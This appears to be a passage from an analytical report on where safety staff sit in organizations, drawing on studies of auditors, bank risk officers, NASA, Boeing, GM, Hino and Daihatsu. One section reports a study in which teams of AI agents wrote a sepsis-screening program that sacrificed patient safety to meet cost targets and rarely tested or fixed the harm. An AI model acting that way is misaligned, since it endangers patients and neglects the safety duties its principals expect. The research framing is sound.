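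A plausible reason for the large contrast with Gujarat is that the trial there removed the plant's power to reward or drop its auditor. An internal auditor with a new reporting line still works among the same managers and may need their goodwill for the next promotion. But the experiments also differ in other ways, most obviously because the Gujarat auditors were working for real money.

### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

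Teams of AI agents are much easier to rearrange than companies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams from nine copies of the same Claude model, made by Anthropic, with one as project manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the team to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to trade safety against savings. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs written by a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer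 as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, clearly helped with three of the five models. Combining the lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and try to fix it, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fitted less well in a second task, recommending news articles, where the gaps were also smaller.

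These results may not carry over to people. The agents had no salaries, careers or friendships to protect, and they didn't resent colleagues who rewrote their work. A human safety lead with formal authority to change anything might still hesitate to overrule a popular manager. The agents were also copies of one model, with similar blind spots, and had been trained to follow their instructions closely, which may make them more likely than people to ignore problems outside their own tasks. The experiment does show that dividing up the work can by itself make safety worse, even when nobody earns a bonus for speed.

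### Risk officers in the banking crisis

Banks are useful for studying reporting lines because many have a chief risk officer and the financial crisis tested them all severely at about the same time. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded how banks were organized at the end of 2006 and followed their results from July 2007 to December 2008. Their full sample was 372 banks, but the results on reporting lines come from about 85 large ones because smaller banks did not publish enough detail.

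Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis. Those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. Aebi and colleagues had expected this, because a chief executive trying to increase sales and profits may not welcome advice to take fewer risks. Most of the study's other measures of risk governance had no significant relationship with bank performance.

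The researchers used reporting lines from before the crisis, which banks could not have chosen in response to losses they had not yet suffered. They also allowed for the banks' size, capital, earlier returns, reliance on deposits and mix of business. But cautious boards may choose both a direct reporting line and safer loans. To separate the effect of the reporting line from that of caution, the researchers would have needed something that changed the reporting line without otherwise affecting the bank's risks. They state that no valid tool of this kind existed.

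The result could also be due to chance, since the study covers only 85 banks and tests many possible explanations for how they performed. Aebi and colleagues collected ten measures of governance by hand and took another nine from databases. If ten unrelated measures had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. The result is more credible because the researchers had a reason to expect it in advance. The opposite results for the two reporting lines add less support than they seem to, because a risk officer who reports to the chief executive usually doesn't report to the board.

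The results may also depend on the period studied. A risk officer who stops a bank from making risky loans in a boom will reduce its profits until the boom ends. Aebi and colleagues accept that a powerful risk officer could therefore make a bank less attractive to investors in good years. If they had compared the same banks in 2005, the banks with the stronger structure might have looked badly run.

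Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, deal with selection more thoroughly. They followed 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and gave each an annual score for the strength of its risk management. The score combines six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
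- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The score roughly measures the risk officer's status and the board's attention. It does not include the reporting line, so the study cannot confirm the result on reporting lines.

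Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk mainly by the average loss on each bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 13 days. The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had smaller losses on their worst days in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher returns on assets and better stock returns.

Selection could distort this comparison in either direction. Aggressive banks may neglect their risk managers, but banks with dangerous businesses may hire strong ones because they need them. Ellul and Yerramilli found some signs of the second pattern. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses had higher scores, as did banks whose chief executives gained more when the share price became more volatile.

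The Russian financial crisis of 1998 made it possible to test which pattern was stronger, because it hurt some banks much more than others. The worst-hit banks' control scores remained lower than those of other banks from 1999 to 2009 and did not rise any faster. If banks chose their controls to match their risks, the worst-hit banks should have strengthened theirs the most. The result looks more like a lasting difference in attitude, with some banks both taking more risks and caring less about controlling them.

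The researchers dealt with this problem mainly by comparing each bank with itself over time. Suppose a cautious bank always scores 0.8 and loses 3% on its worst days, while an aggressive bank always scores 0.4 and loses 6%. Comparing the two banks would suggest that better risk management halves the losses, but comparing each bank with its own past would show no effect, because neither bank changes. In the real data from 1995 to 2010, a bank's losses on its worst days tended to be smaller in the year after its score was higher, which a permanent difference in attitude between banks cannot explain.

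A change in leaders' attitude toward risk could still explain the link between strong risk management and lower risk. After a frightening year, a bank's leaders may sell their riskiest assets and promote the risk officer at the same time, making it look as if the promotion caused the sale. Ellul and Yerramilli tried two further statistical methods to rule this out and concluded that it could not account for the whole result. They also acknowledge that the effects of attitude and risk management are very difficult to separate and that both are probably at work. The study therefore supports some effect of strong risk management but leaves its size uncertain.

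Their figures also show that a title can mean little. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer or equivalent, and by 2008 all of them did, including those that were about to do badly. Pay distinguished the banks better, since even in 2009 the risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. Ellul and Yerramilli mention a related finding by Keys and colleagues (2009) that fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted where risk managers received a larger share of the top executives' pay. High pay could give risk managers more influence, or it could show that the leaders already valued their advice.

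### Executives' pay and the board's priorities

A risk officer may be arguing against colleagues whose pay depends on growth. In the multitask model, strong rewards for measurable results weaken attention to safety. Aebi and colleagues review several studies of banks that are relevant to this idea. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when the chief executive's pay was more closely tied to the bank's results, and if anything, those banks did worse.

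The chief executives in the study did not sell their shares before the crisis or protect themselves against a fall in the price, and they suffered huge losses. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation that they knowingly gambled with other people's money. In terms of the earlier budget example, they bore a substantial share of the loss and still failed to prevent it. That example assumes that managers know how large the risk is. If they do not expect an accident, making them pay for one will not make them careful.

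However, Bebchuk and colleagues (2010), also cited by Aebi and colleagues, found that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out large amounts of performance-based pay between 2000 and 2008. The executives kept their bonuses after the banks collapsed. Both accounts could be true, since an executive can make one fortune before a crash and lose another in it.

It is also unclear whether a strong board makes a bank safer. Beltratti and Stulz studied 98 banks in several countries and found that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Erkens and colleagues (2010) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards also did worse. But Cornett and colleagues (2010) studied about 300 American banks and found that more independent boards and pay more closely tied to results were associated with better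 performance. Aebi and colleagues suggest that many boards had encouraged their banks to take risks that seemed profitable at the time. This limits what a reporting line to the board can achieve, because a board that wants faster growth may hear every warning from its risk officer and still pursue growth.

None of these studies assigned pay or boards at random. A bank that intends to grow quickly may recruit an ambitious chief executive and offer large rewards for growth, so the same plan leads to both the pay and the losses. The Gujarat trial suggests that pay can also promote safety when a company ties it to the accuracy of a report, but someone has to check the report. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

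### From factories and banks to AI companies

AI companies resemble the Gujarat factories when they choose and pay the people who test their models. The conflict of interest is the same whether the testers are an outside firm that wants another contract or a safety unit that depends on the frontier unit for its budget. The remedies used in Gujarat are harder to apply to AI. A pollution auditor measures a known substance at a specific pipe and compares it with a legal limit, so a second visit quickly exposes an invented reading. But two honest testers may get different results from the same AI model because one tried harder to make it misbehave. If a company paid its testers based on how closely their results matched a second team's, both teams might learn to run the same easy tests.

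The bank studies measure losses to the bank and its shareholders, whereas an accident with an AI model might mostly harm the public. Bank risk officers can also support their warnings with long records of defaults and price movements, which AI safety staff lack.

The rarity of serious accidents also makes a direct comparison of AI companies almost useless. Suppose five developers have strong safety units and five have weak ones, and that a strong unit halves the yearly chance of a severe accident from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents is one among the companies with weak units and half an accident among the others. A standard approximation for the number of company-years that a researcher would need in each group is

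n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With risks of 2% and 1%, the answer is about 2,300 company-years in each group, or some 460 years of waiting with five companies in each.

Misleading reports are more common than disasters, so they are much easier to study. With the Gujarat rates of 29% and 5%, the same formula gives a sample size of about 35 independent readings per group. An AI company could run a small version of that trial on its own test reports. It could randomly assign each evaluation to testers whose budget and bonuses come from the frontier unit or to testers paid by another part of the company, and have a third team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. The trial would need tests with reasonably stable results, and the company would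 have to stop the frontier unit from choosing its testers.

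## Accident inquiries at NASA and Boeing

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and after each accident an official inquiry examined where safety staff sat within the agency. Between the accidents, NASA had its head of safety report directly to the agency's top leadership, but most safety work still depended on money from the programs that the staff were checking. Comparing the two inquiries gives some idea of what changing a reporting line can achieve when the source of funding stays the same.

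After two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, Boeing moved its engineers out of the business units' chains of command, and an expert panel later studied how well the change had worked.

### Challenger and the absent safety staff

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed. In a teleconference the evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

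The commission also found that safety staff at two NASA centers worked for the managers they were supposed to check. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to supervisors responsible for preparing shuttles for launch. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

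Before the Challenger accident, NASA had figures that should have alarmed it, but nobody had put them together. On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight through the 25th, Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had one. Marshall's quality director told the commission that "the data just jumps off the page at you." A likely cause was NASA's leak test. The agency had doubled the test pressure, which sometimes blew holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the O-rings. Managers nevertheless told the head of space flight that higher test pressure would reduce the damage.

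Placement can explain only part of this. Quality staff who report to the head of hardware have a reason to judge the hardware leniently, but the commission says people failed to look for a trend, and it also blames staff cuts. NASA declared the shuttle operational after its first test flights, then reduced the safety workforce at Marshall and headquarters even as flights became more frequent.

After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches, meaning that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston, and it did not. But NASA had already dropped the requirement to report many other booster problems to Johnson in 1983. That change came from Johnson's own director of safety, who later said it was meant to streamline the system. A better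 reporting line would not necessarily have prevented that mistake.

### A direct line without a budget

The commission wanted NASA to have a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and enough staff of its own. The head of the office would report directly to NASA's Administrator. NASA created the office and hired its head from the aerospace company Martin Marietta.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the safety office NASA created after the Challenger accident had not met the intent of the Rogers Commission, which investigated that accident. The office's head set policy and gave advice but had no direct authority over safety staff at NASA's centers, who still relied on the centers and their programs for money. In 1990, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that the centers' safety offices got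 most of their funds from activities they were responsible for overseeing. The auditors recommended central funding, which NASA had not introduced when Columbia was lost.

By 2003, each program bought safety services from a center's safety office, and the program's budget affected how much it could buy. The safety staff's jobs therefore depended on the people they were checking, much as the Gujarat auditors depended on the factories.

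NASA's safety roles also overlapped in some ways that its organization chart did not show. One division chief at Johnson represented the center, the shuttle program and the headquarters safety office at important points in the safety process, so several sign-offs came from the same person. He also ran the safety review before each launch on behalf of headquarters, which required him to give an independent assessment of his own work.

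### Columbia and the silent safety staff

A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch in January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. During the mission, engineers had asked for military images of the wing. Program managers refused and told them to show a "mandatory need" for the images, without explaining how to do so. The engineers could not prove that the wing was in danger without the images.

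Safety staff attended the meetings of all three groups that dealt with the foam strike on Columbia, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they "simply listened and concurred". The board attributed their silence to a lack of resources and technical ability independent of the shuttle program. They could either approve the program's analyses or argue in a committee against people who almost always had more information and more analysts. Attending the meetings gave them little influence, as Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority would suggest.

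The chair of the mission's management team was also due to manage launch preparations for the next flight, and the board found that avoiding a delay to that flight was a priority for her. Like the safety chief at Johnson, she had two roles that could conflict.

The 1986 reform may have done some good. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88. However, even if the risk had stayed at one in 25, there would have been about a 13% chance of losing no more than one shuttle in 88 flights. NASA also redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, which would have made flights safer regardless of any change to the safety office. Because the accident record can't show whether the reform worked, the case against it rests on the board's account of how safety staff were funded and what they did in meetings.

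### A technical authority with its own money

The Columbia board chose to recommend changing NASA's organization over improving procedures or grounding the shuttle. Its main proposal was an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements but not for schedule or cost. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. It would decide which events counted as anomalies, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and have the sole power to grant waivers.

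A waiver lets a shuttle fly with a part that does not meet safety requirements. NASA listed 4,222 hazards in its most critical categories and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Under the existing system, the shuttle program controlled the waivers and was also responsible for meeting its budget and launch dates. The proposal would have changed all four parts of placement at once, unlike the 1986 reform, which mainly changed a reporting line.

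A task force had proposed a narrower change in 2002, which would give an independent safety function one of the three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The board considered this proposal imperfect but agreed that such a function should be able to stop a launch.

The board supported its proposal with three organizations that had good safety records:

- The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.
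- SUBSAFE, the Navy's program for preventing submarines from flooding, did not let program managers alter safety requirements without outside approval.
- The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch, had no responsibility for schedule or cost. The failure rate for launches with its involvement was 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

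These comparisons are suggestive, but the board chose the organizations because they had succeeded, and they differed from NASA in other ways. SUBSAFE was relatively protected from budget pressure, and the nuclear program trained its staff relentlessly and kept each director for at least eight years. The Air Force and commercial customers may also have used different rockets. Still, the Navy examples clarify what the board meant by independence. In the nuclear program, the engineers who owned the technical requirements were responsible for safety, which was not left to a separate group of inspectors.

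After the accident, NASA (2004) reported significant changes in its personnel and structure and introduced an Independent Technical Authority. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues built a computer model of NASA's safety culture to analyze the risks of the new authority (*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, 2005). System dynamics models show how quantities such as staffing, workload and risk affect one another over time, so they are useful for studying how a safety unit's success can weaken support for the unit.

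Suppose the company in the theory section's budget example spends $78 million a year on safety, which keeps the yearly risk of an accident at 0.2%. After each year without an accident, head office concludes that it is overspending and cuts the budget by 10%. After ten cuts, the company spends $27 million and the yearly risk is 2.6%, about 13 times the original risk. Yet there is a 90% chance that the first ten years pass without an accident, so each cut will probably look sensible.

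NASA has repeatedly strengthened its safety organization after accidents and cut it back later. An early safety office had disappeared from its organization charts by 1963. Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but NASA reduced its safety workforce once the shuttle seemed routine. It strengthened the safety organization again after the Challenger accident, then cut staff and moved much of the work to contractors in the 1990s. Funding a technical authority from headquarters would protect it from program managers trying to save money, but headquarters could still cut its budget. A fixed budget and a long term for its head, as in the Navy's nuclear program, would make such cuts harder.

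### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

NASA was checking its own spacecraft. In civil aviation, a regulator has to approve each design, but in the United States some of the people who give that approval are employed by the manufacturer.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorize a company to do certification work on its behalf through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing has had one since 2009. Its certifying staff approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but the law requires them to act independently of the company when they do this work. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) counted more than 1,000 people in Boeing's ODA unit.

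Until 2019, Boeing's engineers and certifying staff reported through the separate business units, the company confirmed to FlightGlobal. Each unit had aircraft to deliver and costs to control, and its managers could influence an engineer's pay, promotion and next assignment. This could put pressure on certifying engineers to approve a design even without a direct order, because an engineer who had seen a difficult colleague lose a good assignment would understand the risk of objecting.

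In October 2018 and March 2019, two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) describes "relentless" schedule pressure on staff who built the 737 MAX and says Boeing ignored early warnings from its specialist engineers. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, said the way the company divided up certification work kept MCAS, the aircraft's new flight control software, from getting proper scrutiny. He also alleged that people had hidden or withheld from the FAA flaws in the aircraft's older system for alerting pilots.

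The committee found a similar conflict at GE Aviation. Richard Kucera, a former engineer there, described having to test engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". The conflict lay within a single job, so moving him to a different manager would not have removed it.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it relies heavily on seven whistleblowers. Their accounts cannot show how common the pressure was, and engineers who felt free to object had less reason to contact the Senate. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing was also investigating undue pressure on certifying staff.

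The crashes and the grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company as a whole had a strong financial reason to avoid them. The people making the decisions either bore too little of that loss, as in the earlier budget example, or did not expect it.

### Engineers move under the chief engineer

In September 2019, after a five-month review by a committee of its board, Boeing announced that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, who reported to the chief executive (Boeing, 2019). This moved the engineers' solid line from the business units to the engineering function. Hyslop's successor led 57,000 engineers, according to FlightGlobal (2023).

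Boeing also set up a Product and Services Safety organization to bring together safety work from different parts of the company. It would investigate complaints of undue pressure and oversee the staff who certified aircraft for the FAA. Its head, Beth Pasztor, reported both to Hyslop, the chief engineer, and to a new safety committee of the board, so she could raise concerns with the board without going through him.

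Boeing's new structure had its own weakness. It separated certifying staff from the managers who sold aircraft, but put them under the same chief engineer as the people who designed the aircraft. In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of certification from the design engineers as well as from the business units. The certification administrators and the design engineers still reported to the chief executive through the chief engineer, who could therefore have to settle disputes between them.

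Safety specialists welcomed the changes but doubted whether Boeing would follow through. "The question is, will there be actions to follow," James Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, told FlightGlobal. He suspected that Boeing was partly trying to get ahead of recommendations from other investigations.

### What the expert panel found

In 2020, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and certification work. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, held more than 250 interviews, and examined seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. It concluded that Boeing's reorganization had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with certifying staff or retaliate against them, but that much of the reform was incomplete.

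| Change at Boeing | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Certifying staff moved outside the business units | Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through rankings that affect who is furloughed |
| Engineers got new supervisors | Some certifying engineers had little or no contact with them and still reported to their old supervisors |
| A portal called Speak Up took confidential reports | Employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers |
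| All employees took safety management training | Boeing counted who had finished the course but did not measure what they had learned |
| Executive bonuses took product safety into account | Product safety made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022 |

The FAA's expert panel found that pay and discipline were still not fully separate from safety work. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, helped with the annual audit of their certification work. A manager who decided promotions could also be asked to investigate a safety complaint from their own chain of command. Some certifying staff said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it. Such retaliation is hard to prove because managers change assignments for many reasons.

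The written company procedures that the panel reviewed also still referred to the old organization, and none explained how work should get done in the new one. An engineer who followed them would therefore go back to the people the reform was meant to give engineers some distance from.

Greater independence also seems to have had drawbacks. Some certifying staff and other engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated discussion could look like interference. The panel also heard that certifying engineers in some parts of the company could not exchange information freely during design, which may have held back the engineering. Those who worked far from Boeing's main sites near Seattle felt isolated. Perrow advised combining formal power with everyday contact, and Boeing had found it easier to change the reporting line than to preserve that contact.

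The panel drew on Perrow's work to describe how Boeing's human-factors specialists had lost influence. The specialists had worked closely with pilots and engineers on the 757 and 767, and the panel regarded their work then as the industry's gold standard. Their role declined after the company reorganized, decentralized, cut staff and moved its headquarters away from Seattle. Boeing's leaders told the panel they were rebuilding the group.

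These findings are better evidence of remaining problems than of how much had changed, because the panel did not interview a comparable group before 2019. Some panel members had the impression that Boeing employees treated the interviews as an audit, and some employees mentioned that the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the certification reforms worked, Boeing did not provide any, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms.

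### The door plug and the bonus

On January 5, 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff, but nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Workers there had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and Boeing had no record that it had been opened. In 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for giving factory workers inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

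The accident is weak evidence against the new reporting line for engineers, because the failure happened in the factory and the 2019 realignment had moved engineers rather than production workers. It is better evidence of the reform's limits, since the Senate report had described schedule pressure on production staff, whose managers still had aircraft to deliver. A company that reorganizes after an accident may concentrate on the department that failed and miss a problem developing in another.

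Boeing then changed its performance metrics. For 2022, product safety contributed 5 of the 116 points in the score that determined executives' annual bonuses. In 2024, the company announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial airplane division. The figures are not directly comparable because the second includes manufacturing quality, but the change was large.

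The effect of safety-linked pay depends on what Boeing measures. If the score rises when employees report fewer defects, they can improve it by preventing defects or by not reporting them. Surprise inspections, as in Gujarat, would make defects harder to hide. Attendance at safety training would be easy to measure, but paying people for it might achieve little. Boeing's long-term incentive plan for 2022 already required executives to complete such training.

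### Rival explanations

Schedule pressure is another possible explanation for most of these failures, but it mainly explains why managers wanted to launch, not why the people responsible for checking them failed to object. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA was trying to meet a launch date for a section of the International Space Station, while the White House and Congress had kept its budget tight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered these national decisions part of the cause. On the failure to object, the board had direct evidence about funding and authority. Schedule pressure and structure also reinforce each other, because the same budget cuts that put pressure on managers leave them less money for safety staff.

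The loss of experienced people is an explanation that depends less on organizational placement. Boeing engineers used a computer tool called Crater to estimate the foam damage to Columbia, although the piece of foam was about 400 times as large as the objects the tool was designed for. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. NASA's shuttle program had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk, and Columbia's was the first mission that the Houston team analyzed without guidance from California. Safety staff with a separate budget might have questioned the result, but only if some of them understood Crater.

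Placement can affect how much experience a team has, because a reorganization can drive experts away. Boeing's human-factors group seems to have declined partly for this reason. The expert panel also found that experienced certifying staff had left or retired during the pandemic and that Boeing was not replacing them fast enough. The remaining experts had less time to train others. A new reporting line could not replace the lost experience, and the pandemic would have caused some of that loss under the old structure too.

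Weak regulation is a stronger explanation at Boeing than at NASA. In early 2021, the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency, or about 60 each. The FAA had also ignored some of its own specialists. One of its engineers warned that the 787's lithium-ion battery needed a fireproof enclosure. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the agency certified the aircraft without one, then grounded it after battery fires and required a steel box. FAA staff later told the expert panel that agency managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's certifying staff, without consulting either group. Even well-protected certifying staff at Boeing have little power if the regulator does not support them.

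Independent outside reviewers can also be wrong. After the 1967 fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise NASA. In 1996, the panel reviewed a contract that would hand much of the shuttle's operation and safety work to a private company and found no unacceptable new risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's management of risk. The panel had the independence from the shuttle program that NASA's own safety staff lacked, but it still did not foresee the problem.

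The case that placement matters is fairly strong for NASA, because inquiries 17 years apart found that safety staff depended on the people they checked, even though the agency had created a senior safety post in between. At Boeing, the effect of the new reporting line is harder to isolate, because after 2019 the company also changed its board, training and bonuses, Congress passed a new safety law, and many experienced employees left.

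## Inquiries at carmakers and self-driving companies

Boeing knew which managers it wanted to protect its engineers from when it moved them out of the business units. General Motors (GM) had more trouble working out who was responsible for leaving cars with a dangerous ignition switch on the road for more than a decade. Its investigator found that many committees had discussed the switch, but could not identify anyone who had clearly decided what to do about it.

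Other inquiries in the car industry cover falsified tests at two Toyota subsidiaries, Hino and Daihatsu, and crashes of self-driving cars built by Uber and by GM's subsidiary Cruise. Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise are the closest parallels to a frontier AI unit, because both developed AI with a larger company's money.

### A safety defect filed as an annoyance

The ignition switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2014, GM began recalling about 2.6 million cars, mostly small models such as the Chevrolet Cobalt. GM first linked the fault to 13 deaths, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

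GM hired former federal prosecutor Anton Valukas, whose team interviewed more than 230 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found that staff had treated stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", which they considered "something annoying but not particularly problematic", as quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

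Because of this label, proposals to fix the switch went to committees that considered changes to cars already in production, where a repair had to be worth its cost. In 2005, GM staff closed an early inquiry without a fix because the possible solutions would take too long, cost too much or only partly work. If they had classified the fault as a safety defect, they would have been discussing a recall instead of whether a repair made business sense.

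*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a GM committee that brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would recognize when a fault in one part affected another. GM staff still missed the connection between a stalled engine and airbags that did not inflate.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry had found no evidence that any employee made trade-offs between safety and cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. The committees did weigh costs, but her statement could still be true if their members believed safety was not at stake. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that GM's top recall committees had approved a recall for stalling alone in May 2004, after a long dispute with the federal regulator. That recall covered different models,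 but some senior people at GM evidently knew that stalling could be a safety defect.

Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Requiring several approvals makes a company safer only when doing nothing is the safe option. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, extra reviewers stop more dangerous projects, but at GM the project awaiting approval was the repair, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime. If each of four committees approved 80% of worthwhile repairs, only 41% would get through all four.

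The people who could order a recall also lacked information. GM's outside lawyers were warning by 2011 that the airbag problem could lead to costly verdicts, but the engineer assigned to investigate discounted the switch as a cause. An expert for a law firm suing GM later X-rayed two switches and found that GM had changed the part. Even then, nobody immediately told the recall committee about the deaths, and the committee waited several more months, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

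GM removed 15 employees and disciplined five. In March 2014, it also appointed Jeff Boyer to a new post, vice president for global vehicle safety, which made one executive responsible for safety from development to recalls. Boyer had direct access to Barra and the board, but he reported to the head of vehicle engineering, whose department designed the cars.

GM then issued a record number of recalls, which one speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing called "a good sign". But Congress and regulators were watching GM closely by then, so it might have recalled more cars even without the new post.

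### Falsified tests at Hino and Daihatsu

GM staff misunderstood a fault, but staff at Hino, a truck maker that Toyota has controlled since 2001, falsified evidence. In 2022, a committee of outside experts found false emissions data going back to at least 2003. Hino's president, Satoshi Ogiso, said engine development teams knew they could not meet their targets and felt so pressured that they falsified test results, according to the Associated Press' *Japan truck maker Hino says emissions data faked for 20 years*. The teams producing the test results were therefore the same ones that would miss a deadline if an engine failed.

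The committee described an organization in which people were "unable to say what they cannot do" (Lincoln Daily News, *Toyota unit falsified emissions data from at least 2003, probe finds*, 2022). Japan's transport ministry had asked Hino in 2016 whether its tests had involved any misconduct, and Hino gave a false answer (Net Zero Investor, *Hino Motors admits misconduct in emissions-related testing*). The question achieved little because the ministry relied on Hino to investigate itself.

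In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, the small-car maker Daihatsu admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests. An outside committee then found 174 more irregularities, covering 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Staff had sometimes tested one side of a car instead of both. Toyota and Daihatsu knew of no resulting accidents.

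The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, said staff felt intense pressure to pass crash tests on the first attempt because each repeat destroyed another car, Daily Sabah reported. If a new model must pass ten tests and has a 90% chance of passing each one the first time, its chance of passing all ten on the first attempt is only 35%. A schedule with no room for repeats would fail for about two models in three, even if the engineers did good work.

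According to the Manila Bulletin (2023), the committee also blamed managers' lack of expertise and concluded that nobody would have detected cheating. In the Gujarat trial, auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements without warning. Daihatsu's test staff apparently did not worry about such checks, and honestly reporting a failed test would have disrupted their colleagues' launch schedule.

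It is unclear how much the parent company contributed. Kaiami did not hold Toyota responsible and said Daihatsu had been trying to meet expectations it had placed on itself, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. But in January 2024, Toyota (2024) announced that a third company in its group, Toyota Industries, had committed irregularities when certifying three diesel engines. The three cases could have a common cause, such as pressure from Toyota, or the earlier scandals may have made the companies search harder for irregularities.

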